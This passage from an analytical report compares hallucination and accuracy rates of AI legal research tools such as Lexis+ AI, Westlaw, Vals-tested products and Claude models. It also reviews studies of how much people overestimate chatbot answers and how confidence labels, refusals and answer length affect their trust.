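| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same overall hallucination rate, but a lawyer would have had very different experiences with them. Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and checklists written by the company's own lawyers, and it did not fully answer almost two-thirds of the queries. When it answered directly, its answer was wrong or cited a source that did not support it nearly half the time, about as often as GPT-4. A lawyer who took its frequent refusals as a sign of caution, and so trusted its answers, would have overestimated their reliability.

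Westlaw's tool hallucinated less than GPT-4 overall but gave fewer accurate responses, because it left three times as many incomplete. Access to a legal database clearly helped Lexis+ AI, but the benefit to Westlaw's tool is harder to see in these numbers.

With 202 queries, chance in the choice of questions could move a rate of 17% by about five points in either direction, and a rate of 33% by about six. The results for each type of query are less certain still. This table gives the share of all responses that contained a hallucination:

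| Query type | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 20% | 34% | 14% | 43% |
| Specific to a place or time | 19% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
| False premise | 18% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| Factual recall | 3% | 17% | 13% | 57% |

GPT-4 handled 20 of the 22 false-premise queries accurately, and Lexis+ AI and Westlaw handled 16 each, although the researchers had expected these queries to cause trouble because language models tend to agree with their users. The 30 factual recall queries also produced few hallucinations in the commercial tools, but Westlaw avoided them mostly by not answering. It gave incomplete responses to 23 of the 30, including nine of the ten that asked who wrote an opinion.

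Twenty simple queries asked for well-established legal rules, such as the fair use factors. Lexis+ AI answered all 20 accurately, but nine of Westlaw's answers and one of GPT-4's contained a hallucination. These results give lawyers no reason to assume that a tool good enough for hard questions is reliable on textbook ones.

### Kinds of legal hallucination

Most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe in detail involve real cases. In four of the ten Westlaw examples they print, the tool's answer stated the opposite of what a court had decided. One of these answers cited *Robers v. United States* for the claim that collateral received by a lender counts as a return of part of a fraudulent loan, which the Supreme Court had rejected in that case.

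Other answers mixed up who said or did what in a case. One credited a court with recognising that players of the online game Second Life owned the digital content they made, but the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

The tools also made errors about the ranking of courts. According to one Westlaw answer, the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court on federal law, which it has no power to do. The Nebraska decision does not mention the other case. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on car searches as good law and cited the case that had abolished it as support.

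In one instance of outright invention, a Westlaw answer falsely attributed a paragraph to the federal bankruptcy rules. The paragraph seems to have come from a 1996 court decision that the software had retrieved.

Because the tools listed the documents they had retrieved, the researchers could often work out what had gone wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw. Faulty reasoning about the retrieved documents contributed to 28% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 61% of those from Westlaw. A hallucination can have more than one cause, and the researchers inferred these causes without seeing how the tools worked internally. If they were right, a list of relevant-looking cases under a Westlaw answer was weak evidence that the answer described those cases correctly.

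The researchers saw Westlaw's tool sometimes repeat propositions from overruled cases without citing the cases, which left out the citation that would have exposed the error. They suspect that the tool wrote the text first, added citations afterwards, and omitted any case with a red flag, Westlaw's warning that a decision is no longer good law on some point. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers from bad cases removed citations from the sentences most likely to be false.

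### Why longer answers contain more errors

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A longer answer makes more claims, and under the marking rules one false claim was enough to make the whole answer a hallucination. If an answer makes n claims and each has the same independent probability p of being false, then:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

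If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with five claims has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of containing an error, and an answer with ten claims has an 18.3% chance. Each claim in the longer answer is just as reliable, but the answer as a whole is nearly twice as likely to contain a mistake and takes twice as long to check.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the difference in error rates between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw comes from answer length. About 79% of the direct answers from Lexis+ AI were free of hallucinations. Westlaw's answers were 1.6 times as long. If its claims had been just as reliable, and their number had grown in proportion to the words, about 0.79^1.6 = 69% of its answers would have been free of hallucinations, for an error rate of 31%. The actual rate was 44%, so length might explain a little under half of the difference. Length cannot explain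 the results of Ask Practical Law AI, which gave the shortest answers, yet 46% of its direct answers contained hallucinations.

Real errors are not independent, because a tool that misreads a case in its first paragraph will probably build on the misreading in the second. Mistakes therefore cluster in some answers and are absent from others, which makes the effect of length smaller than the formula predicts.

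A study that compares users' beliefs with measured error rates should use the same unit for both. A lawyer who thinks that 2% of a tool's statements are false and a researcher who finds errors in 18% of its answers may both be right, because the first figure counts statements and the second counts whole answers. Subtracting one from the other would wrongly suggest that the lawyer greatly overestimates the tool's reliability.

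### The dispute over Westlaw

The results first released in May 2024 did not cover Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access, so the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. Critics called the comparison unfair because Lexis+ AI searches case law and statutes and Ask Practical Law AI does not.

Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that when researchers asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the tool accepted the false premise and attributed her dissent to her views on international copyright. Ginsburg had joined the majority. Greg Lambert, who manages research services at a law firm, put the same question to the Westlaw tool and got the right answer. Thomson Reuters, which makes both tools, said the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for something it was not meant to do. Daniel Ho, one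 of the researchers, told LawSites that the company's refusals to give them access to the Westlaw tool showed how little transparency there was in the market.

Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool, and they ran the queries on it between 23 and 27 May. As the critics had said, it was a better research tool than Ask Practical Law AI, giving about twice as many accurate responses, but it also produced about twice as many hallucinations. LawSites, reporting on the new results, concluded that the Westlaw product had not done well.

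LexisNexis told the trade news site Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate than the Stanford study had found (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024). It still used the study in its advertising, telling customers that Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI (*Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*).

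In Thomson Reuters' reply, Dahn put the accuracy of AI-Assisted Research at about 90%. The company had tested the tool on hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each result and a more senior lawyer settling disagreements. Dahn suggested that the researchers found more errors because they included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compares Thomson Reuters's 90% accuracy figure for Westlaw with the Stanford study's 42%, but the two numbers may not measure the same thing. The study did not count incomplete responses as accurate. Counting every response without a hallucination as accurate would raise its figure to 67%, and overlooking small mistakes that did not affect the conclusion would raise it further.

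The mix of questions does not seem to explain the gap between the study's results and Thomson Reuters' claim. Westlaw's hallucination rate was lowest for factual recall, at 17%, so no combination of the study's four categories could bring it down to 10%. Its highest accuracy was 73%, on false-premise questions. Thomson Reuters could still be right if its customers ask easier questions within each category, and the researchers acknowledge that their queries were meant to be challenging and do not represent everything lawyers ask. Only the companies know what their customers ask, and a blog quoted in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) observes that they responded to the study by citing internal data without publishing it.

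By August 2024, customers had asked the Westlaw tool over 1.5 million questions. Even at 90% accuracy, about 150,000 of the answers would have been inaccurate.

The age of the products is a stronger objection for anyone choosing a tool now. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the researchers had finished testing the first, and said that it fixed many of the problems. Both companies have since introduced further assistants, Protégé and a new CoCounsel, and GPT-4 is long out of date. The results therefore don't show how today's tools perform, which later tests measure. The researchers made repeat testing easier by keeping a random half of their queries private, so that developers could not train a model on them.

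### Do errors matter if lawyers check?

By August 2024 the two sides had come closer on what counts as an error. *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) argued that "hallucination" was too narrow because people often use it only for fabrications, and that customers care at least as much about real cases that do not fit the question. Magesh and colleagues had made much the same complaint about the companies' advertising.

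Dahn and Magesh and colleagues disagree about how much harm citation errors do. Dahn considers a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer a low risk, because a lawyer will notice it on reading the case. Entirely wrong answers are more dangerous, but Dahn calls them rare. Magesh and colleagues think that a real case cited for the wrong point may be worse than an invented one, because it is harder to spot. A database search exposes an invented case in seconds, but a lawyer has to read and understand a real case to see that it doesn't support the point.

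Dahn and the researchers are describing the same error, but Dahn has in mind a lawyer who reads every cited case before relying on it, while the researchers worry about one who sees a working link and checks no further. Dahn reports that lawyers who tried the tool before its launch said they would never trust an AI answer without checking the sources. People do not always do what they say they will, however, and many participants in the chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues checked nothing, although they had less to lose than a lawyer. Dahn's own standard would require lawyers to check every answer even if the error rate were 1%.

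### Why this is not a measure of overestimation

The companies' claims don't show what their customers believed. A lawyer who had read that Lexis+ AI was "100% hallucination-free" might have expected no errors, which, by the study's results, would overestimate its reliability by 17 percentage points. But lawyers are used to reading claims sceptically, and many had heard about colleagues punished for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Some may have expected the new tools to make more errors than they did.

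The claims are also poor substitutes because they measure different things. LexisNexis promised that its linked citations were real, which doesn't show what share of its answers were right. Thomson Reuters did give a percentage for answers. A lawyer who believed its 90% figure and put the study's 202 queries to Westlaw would overestimate the tool's reliability by 90 − 42 = 48 points if the lawyer took "accurate" to mean correct and properly supported, and by 90 − 67 = 23 points if it meant only free of hallucinations.

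Thomson Reuters published the 90% figure only after the study came out. Before that, customers who opened AI-Assisted Research saw a notice that it could "occasionally produce inaccuracies". One lawyer might take "occasionally" to mean one answer in a hundred, and another one in five.

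## Legal research tools compared with lawyers in 2025 and 2026

Magesh and colleagues measured how often AI research assistants made mistakes in 2024, but did not test lawyers on the same questions. In July 2025, Vals AI, an American company that tests AI systems, gave 200 legal research questions to four AI products and to lawyers working without generative AI. The products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

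The results in Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) suggest that a lawyer can overestimate a tool's reliability and still be right to use it. They do not cover the products most American lawyers use, because Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part.

### How Vals ran the test

Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss wrote the questions, which were meant to represent everyday private practice. They also supplied reference answers and the sources a good answer should cite. Vals later dropped one question because it named the wrong jurisdiction, which left 199.

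Three of the four products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, are AI research assistants for lawyers. The fourth was ChatGPT, which could search the web. Vals gave each product the question in a single prompt that named the jurisdiction to search, with no follow-up.

A US law firm supplied lawyers who had experience in legal research. The lawyers had two weeks to answer the same questions, using any resource except generative AI.

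Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing which came from a person. At least two people marked each answer, and Vals averaged their marks. A third person checked every zero.

| Criterion | Weight | Marks | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 0–3 | A correct answer with only minor omissions |
| Authoritativeness | 40% | 0–3 | Valid citations that include those in the reference answer |
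| Appropriateness | 10% | 0–2 | Clear text that a lawyer could send to a client immediately |

### What Vals found

The three legal products averaged 80% accuracy, as did ChatGPT. The lawyers' accuracy was 71%, according to LawSites. The legal products scored higher than ChatGPT on authoritativeness (76% to 70%), which Vals attributes to their access to legal databases. The lawyers came last on all three criteria.

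The products beat the lawyers on 150 questions. Vals reports that the average margin was 31 points where the AI products won and nine points where the lawyers won. These margins are hard to reconcile with the overall scores. If the lawyers won the other 49 questions, the products should have finished about 21 points ahead:

(150 × 31 − 49 × 9) / 199 ≈ 21

Their actual lead was between five and nine points. Vals may have calculated the margins differently, and the overall scores are the safer guide.

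Scores averaged 14 points lower on the fourteen questions that covered the law of more than one jurisdiction. ChatGPT was the only participant whose score did not fall. This is too few questions to establish the size of the drop, but later tests found the same weakness.

One of the 14 questions was how many US states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer listed three states, with a note that Colorado's programme would end on 1 July 2025, just as Vals began collecting answers. Counsel Stack timed out, and Alexi summarised a secondary source without looking up each state's law. The lawyers scored 55%.

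### When an overrated tool is still the better choice

Suppose a tool answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a lawyer working alone answers 70 correctly. The lawyer believes the tool gets 95 right. The lawyer overestimates the tool by 15 percentage points but is still right to prefer it to working alone. The overestimate does harm if it leads the lawyer to skip checks that would have caught some of the tool's 20 errors.

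Comparing a tool with lawyers therefore helps a lawyer decide whether to use it, but the tool's own error rate matters more for deciding how much to check. Both decisions also depend on time. LawSites reports that the lawyers took about 23 minutes per question, while the AI products took seconds or minutes. A lawyer could spend much of the time saved on reading the product's sources.

The lawyers' 69% baseline depends on how hard they tried. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* points out that they seem to have had no strong incentive to keep working on a question and no supervising partner to send back a weak answer. A lawyer with a client's money at stake might score higher.

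The marking also favoured longer answers. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations or trade associations. It generally has none over purely charitable organisations, with exceptions such as when an association does business for its members' benefit. The AI products explained the exceptions and scored 80–100%. The lawyers gave the statutory definition and one court ruling with little explanation, and scored 18%. Vals thinks lawyers tend to write short, direct answers, which lost marks here for leaving out parts of the reference answer.

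But the lawyers had fewer scores of zero. A person who earns two marks out of three on every question averages 67%, the same as a tool that earns three marks on two questions and none on a third, but the tool's wrong answer could lose a case.

Scores also varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. The lawyers scored 100% on a question about California's remedies when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker", because they recognised that it concerned the sale of securities. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some answered as if it were about real estate. A securities lawyer who knew the overall results might therefore be wrong to prefer AI for that question.

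Vals had the lawyers record how long they took, but its report doesn't include their estimates of how many answers they had got right or how well the AI products would do. We therefore can't tell whether they overestimated themselves or the products. Lawyers may well overestimate their own unaided research, as those who searched the STAIRS database probably did.

### Why 80% accuracy does not mean a 20% error rate

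Vals gave partial credit, while the 2024 study counted the share of answers that contained a hallucination, so subtracting the products' 80% accuracy from 100% does not give a figure comparable to the study's hallucination rates of 17–33%.

An average accuracy of 80% could mean that 80% of the answers earned three marks and the rest earned none. It could also mean that only 40% earned three marks and the other 60% earned two:

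0.4 × 3/3 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8

An answer could receive two marks because it contained a minor factual error or because it left something out. The 2024 study would have counted an answer with the error as a hallucination, but not one with the omission. Converting one measure to the other therefore requires the individual marks and the reasons for them.

The overall scores are even further from an error rate. Take an answer that contains a minor factual error, cites all the right sources and is too wordy:

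0.5 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 78%

This flawed answer's score equals the best product's average. Under the same rules, an answer with the wrong conclusion could score 50% if its citations and presentation were perfect.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later test by researchers at Vals, shows how large the difference between the two kinds of marking can be. It has 413 questions written by practising lawyers, each with a list of points, about nine on average, that a correct answer must include. It gives a partial-credit score and an "all-pass" score, which counts an answer as correct only if it includes every required point and its citations are valid. A language model marks the answers. In a trial, it agreed with the majority of three lawyers on 87.4% of the individual points.

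Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the 13 models in the paper, scored 85.4% with partial credit, but only 42.9% of its answers were fully correct. In August, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, scored 90.6% with partial credit and got 55.3% of answers fully correct. Models have continued to improve, and Vals AI later ranked one with 53.85% of answers fully correct only sixth out of 94.

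As with the longer answers in the 2024 study, small gaps add up when an answer must cover many points. A lawyer who called Opus 5 "about 90% accurate" would be right about its partial-credit score but would overestimate the share of fully correct answers by 35 percentage points.

About 41% of the failed answers in the paper missed a point that the question writers had marked as central. Drozdov and colleagues warn that the models' fluent answers can look authoritative even when the main conclusion is wrong. But the test has no lawyer baseline, and lawyers who write short answers might also fail many questions under all-pass marking. The 55.3% is how often an answer from Opus 5 needs no correction, and it doesn't show whether a lawyer would do better alone.

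The test also supports the earlier finding about multiple jurisdictions. On questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions or the laws of different states, the models gave fully correct answers 20.4% of the time, compared with 29.9% on other questions. Every model did worse on the questions that required reconciling authorities, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of required points and sources.

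### Immigration law and recent changes

In October 2026, Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* tested 25 general-purpose models on 262 questions that experts wrote from the point of view of seven kinds of user, including employers and university advisers. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, covered 75.4% of the required points on average but gave a fully correct answer to only 26.3% of the questions.

The models did much worse on recent law, covering 64.0% of the points about established law but only 7.3% of those about rules from 2025 and 2026. Web search helped, but even the best model with search covered only 43.1% of the recent points. A user who has found a model reliable on settled law could therefore greatly overestimate its reliability on a rule that changed recently.

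The models were also better at explaining general rules than at applying them to the person asking. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that 23 models tested on civil legal problems had a similar weakness. They met only 30–50% of the criteria for directing people to local services.

Lind (2026), in *The Throughline*, explains why people with immigration problems may not notice what a chatbot's answer leaves out. An asylum seeker may not know that the US generally denies applications from people who have been in the country for more than a year. If they do not say when they arrived, the chatbot may not mention the deadline, and its confident tone gives them no reason to suspect an omission. This could plausibly lead users to overestimate a chatbot's reliability, but Immigration Bench did not measure what users believed about the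 answers.

### Companies that kept their results private

Vals's October 2025 report covered only products whose makers had agreed to take part, and the makers could withdraw before publication. The published scores are therefore probably higher than those of the market as a whole.

When the makers of weak tools withdraw from a comparison, the published average can hide overestimation even if every published score is correct. Suppose five tools would score 60%, 70%, 80%, 80% and 90%, an average of 76%. If the makers of the two weakest tools withdraw, the published average rises to 83%. A lawyer who believes such tools average 85% overestimates them by nine points, but the overestimate appears to be less than two points when measured against the published average.

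Companies have withdrawn from both of Vals AI's legal reports. Vals evaluated Lexis+ AI for the first, from February 2025, but LexisNexis withdrew it from the published sections. That report covered seven tasks, such as summarising documents, and left legal research for a separate study. Some vendors had signed up for the research test when it was part of the first report, but Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that they opted out once it became separate.

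According to LawSites, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis gave no reason for staying out of the research study. A third large company, vLex, agreed to enter its assistant, Vincent AI, but withdrew before publication, saying the test was not designed for enterprise AI tools.

A withdrawal does not prove that a product did badly. Artificial Lawyer suggests that a leading brand has more to lose than a small company from finishing even one point behind a rival. Vendors have also complained that products change in the months between a test and its publication. But companies can still advertise the results they like. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* tells customers that its CoCounsel assistant outperformed other vendors in the first Vals study on core tasks such as summarising documents. A customer could easily mistake this for evidence about legal research,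 which the study did not test.

At least one participant in the research study is also a Vals customer. Blind marking by outside lawyers limits how much this could affect the scores, but not how much it could affect which companies choose to take part.

### Tests of current Westlaw, Lexis and Harvey products

The most recent independent test of Westlaw and Lexis tools covers only their fifty-state surveys, which compare the law on one subject across the country. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a particular state has a particular rule. The questions come from tables of state unemployment insurance law that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling.

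| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI Jurisdictional Surveys | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI (Protégé) | 64% | 69% | 29% |

Westlaw's tool found most of the rules, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI missed most of the rules, and its recall was not much higher than the lawyers' 20% in the STAIRS test. The Department's table lists 38 states that let workers qualify for benefits using an alternative period of earnings. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI which states allow this, it returned 19, including 15 from the table, and missed the other 23. The companies market these tools as a way to avoid missing relevant laws.

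Some features of the test may have counted against the commercial tools. Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the context from their questions. On a sample of 24 answers, Lexis+ AI's accuracy rose from 66% to 83% when it was asked about three states at a time. Some of the researchers had also developed STARA, the rival tool that came first with 83%.

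The researchers checked the 181 cases in which STARA seemed to have reported a rule that did not exist, and found that 135 of the rules were real but the Department's lawyers had missed them. At least 8% of the reference answers were therefore wrong. Correcting them raised STARA's accuracy to 92%, but the researchers did not recalculate the commercial tools' scores. Those scores could rise, or they could fall if the tools had received credit for missing the same rules as the lawyers.

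This test does not show how well the same companies' assistants answer ordinary research questions. According to LLRX, Protégé was released in January 2025 and the new CoCounsel in August 2025, both after the Stanford test. Harvey, a legal AI company, became relevant to legal research only in June 2025, when it integrated its assistant with LexisNexis, according to Legal IT Insider. Vals had tested Harvey earlier that year, but on other tasks. Harvey has since published its own benchmark, but Drozdov and colleagues note that it gives AI agents a fixed set of documents for each case, so it does not test whether the agents can find the relevant law.

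As of December 2026, no public independent test appears to cover general legal research answers from the current versions of CoCounsel, Protégé or Harvey. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that studies of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes quickly, and that they measure different tasks. A researcher who asked lawyers how often CoCounsel's research answers were right would have no independent figure to compare with their estimates.

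## Asking people how likely an AI answer is to be right

The most direct way to measure overestimation is to show people AI answers that researchers have already checked, and ask how likely each one is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues did this with quiz questions. On multiple-choice questions, people's average confidence in two language models was at least 17 percentage points higher than the models' accuracy. They were also only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

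Those models are now obsolete, and researchers have since used newer ones to test whether people judge answers better when a chatbot sometimes refuses to answer or displays its confidence. Refusals made no difference, and confidence labels made very little. Newer models are also often too confident in their own answers, so displaying that confidence can make users overconfident too.

### How the researchers measured confidence

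The 301 participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In the first experiment, 122 of them read the models' ordinary explanations. The other 179 read explanations that the researchers had altered in a second experiment.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions in subjects such as physics and world history. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions, typically in two words. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Participants who saw multiple-choice questions then chose their own answer. Those who saw trivia questions gave only the probability, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

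The researchers also checked whether the models had information about their own reliability that the explanations left out. They used the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next piece of text as it writes, which participants did not see. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probability of the chosen letter (A, B, C or D) as the model's confidence. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

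In an illustration from the paper, a model gives its chosen answer a 46% probability of being right, but a person who reads its explanation puts it at 95%. Steyvers told UC Irvine (2025) that there is "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know", which the researchers call the calibration gap. The gap compares people's confidence with the model's, not with whether the answers are correct, so it differs from overestimation. If a model is too confident, people who adopt its confidence will still overestimate its reliability.

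### How far people overestimated the models

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, people | AUC, model | AUC, people | People's overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 0.75 | 0.59 | 18–26 points |
| PaLM2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 0.75 | 0.60 | 17–29 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0–17 points |

The ranges in the last column follow from two of the paper's measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) adds up excess and insufficient confidence. The researchers also report an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence was too high, and multiplies each gap by the confidence in that bin:

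overconfidence error = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × conf(Bₘ) × max(0, conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ))

Confidence is never above 1, so multiplying the gaps by it cannot make them larger. For GPT-3.5, people's ECE was 26.4 points and their overconfidence error was 22.0. Excess confidence therefore made up at least 22.0 of the 26.4 points, and insufficient confidence at most 4.4. Overestimation is the difference between the two, so it was at least 17.6 points and could have been as high as 26.4 if people's confidence was never too low.

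Overconfidence made up at least 83% of people's calibration error for GPT-3.5 and at least 79% for PaLM2. For GPT-4o mini, it could have made up as little as 51%, in which case overconfidence and underconfidence would have nearly cancelled out.

These results depend heavily on the choice of questions. The researchers wanted answers at every level of model confidence, so they included more hard questions than a random sample would have. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. Participants' average confidence in its answers was between 63% and 80%. If they had been equally confident about the larger sample, they would have underestimated the model by 5 to 22 percentage points, although they would probably have been somewhat more confident about easier questions.

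The multiple-choice result is more robust. GPT-3.5 got 63% of the full MMLU test right, and participants' average confidence in its answers was about 70% or more. They would probably have overestimated its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions too, but by less.

The models' own confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than people's estimates did. The area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance, was 0.75–0.78 for the models and 0.59–0.60 for people. The explanations evidently failed to convey much of the information in the models' probabilities.

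Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% judged GPT-3.5's answers in it with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, and the researchers found no evidence of a real difference. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A lawyer judging an answer about law would presumably do better than people who rated themselves knowledgeable, but the experiment did not include such experts.

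### Uncertain wording and longer explanations

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write nine versions of each explanation. The versions began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure" that the answer was correct, and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest versions gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, and ran to about nine words.

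The wording of an answer had a large effect on people's confidence in it. For all three models, people were less confident in "not sure" answers than in "somewhat sure" ones, and less confident in "somewhat sure" answers than in "sure" ones. The Bayes factor for each difference was above 100, meaning the data were over 100 times more probable if the difference was real than if there was none.

Longer explanations also made people more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People's average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only an answer and a statement of certainty. The researchers suggest that people used length as a shortcut for judging accuracy.

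The effect of length could matter more for research tools than for quizzes. In the experiment, longer explanations raised confidence without changing accuracy, because the answer stayed the same. In the Stanford and Yale test of legal tools, Westlaw gave longer answers than Lexis+ AI, and its answers contained errors more often. If lawyers respond to length as the experiment's participants did, longer answers could be less likely to be entirely correct and still make lawyers more confident.

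The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they paired "not sure" with a model confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" with 65–75%, and "sure" with anything higher. They applied this rule to the ratings they already had, keeping only those where a participant had happened to see the matching version, and did not run a new experiment.

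| Model | People's ECE, ordinary explanations | People's ECE, matched wording | People's AUC, ordinary explanations | People's AUC, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 points | 15.0 points | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | 29.1 points | 22.5 points | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.5 points | 11.1 points | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The improvement is probably real but somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on these same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, ECE was 20.3 points and AUC was 0.65, still better than with ordinary explanations.

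Asking a model to sound unsure could also change its reasoning. One short explanation began with doubt that the answer was A and ended with D as the correct answer. In a further experiment with 81 people, the researchers had the models reword the original explanations, and matching again improved both measures.

Matched wording did not help participants answer more questions correctly. They could now tell that an answer was doubtful, but they did not know enough to replace it with a better one. A researcher with access to the sources could use the same warning to decide what to check, which may be a more realistic benefit.

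### Do refusals make the other answers more believable?

A tool that sometimes declines to answer might seem more careful, and people might trust the answers it does give more. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested this with 599 people. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct answer and a deliberately false one to each of 36 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Each participant saw 18 questions. The system refused to answer none, two or four of them, depending on the group, and half of the answers it gave were false.

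Participants rated the accuracy of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged about 3.9 and false ones about 3.1, which is slightly above the middle of the scale. Participants could therefore tell correct answers from false ones to some extent. The number of refusals made no detectable difference to either rating.

Participants were right to ignore the refusals, because half of the remaining answers were false in every group. If a real tool refuses mainly the questions it would get wrong, its other answers deserve more trust, but the experiment does not show whether people would learn this. Frequent refusals do not always mean that a tool's other answers are reliable. In the 2024 test, Ask Practical Law AI often failed to answer fully, but was still unreliable when it did answer. The experiment gives some reason to think that its users would not have taken its frequent refusals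 as a sign of reliability.

Like other scale ratings, these accuracy ratings cannot be used to calculate how much people overestimate the AI. Participants did use a percentage scale to rate how confident they thought the AI was. But subtracting the AI's actual accuracy from these percentages would not measure overestimation either, because a person can be certain that a chatbot is confident and also certain that it is wrong.

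People disliked refusals more than answers they considered less accurate. Average satisfaction was about 3.8 for correct answers, 3.0 for false ones and 1.2 for unexplained refusals. A short explanation raised satisfaction with refusals to 1.9 when they were rare, but made no significant difference when they were frequent. Nahar and colleagues warn that training models on users' preferences may therefore teach the models to guess. User satisfaction is also a poor substitute for perceived accuracy when measuring overestimation.

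### Labels that show how confident the chatbot is

*When Should I Trust This?* tested a more explicit signal. In its main experiment, 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates, or what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a wrong answer, such as a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of the correct 100 mg.

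Many of the screenshots also indicated high or low confidence, using a written label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or assured or cautious wording. Others showed source icons or no indicator.

| Screenshot | Average perceived accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.78 |
| Wrong answer | 3.63 |
| High-confidence indicator | 3.77 |
| Low-confidence indicator | 3.62 |

Changing the confidence indicator from low to high raised the ratings about as much as changing the answer from wrong to right, and both effects were small. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, the difference in ratings between correct and wrong answers corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55. The indicator's effect did not depend on whether the answer was correct, so high confidence also made wrong answers more believable. No type of indicator significantly outperformed any other type, or the absence of an indicator,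 on perceived accuracy.

These effects are much weaker than those in the other two experiments, perhaps because each person saw only one answer. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants read 40 explanations with varying degrees of certainty, so they could compare "I am not sure" with "I am sure". Nahar and colleagues' participants could compare 18 answers. Someone who sees a single "low confidence" label cannot know whether the chatbot attaches it to one answer in fifty or to half of them. Regular users of a research tool see many answers, so the screenshot experiment may understate how much labels could help them.

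Interviews with eight people aged 16 to 29 suggest another reason. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. A person who reads "85% confident" as "already checked" will probably check less than one who expects 15% of such answers to be wrong.

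### Why a model's own confidence may not correct users

Even if everyone understood the percentage, it would correct their beliefs only if it were accurate. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to state how likely their answers were to be right. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but 79% of their answers were correct. Users who adopted the stated confidence would have overestimated the models' accuracy by nine percentage points on average.

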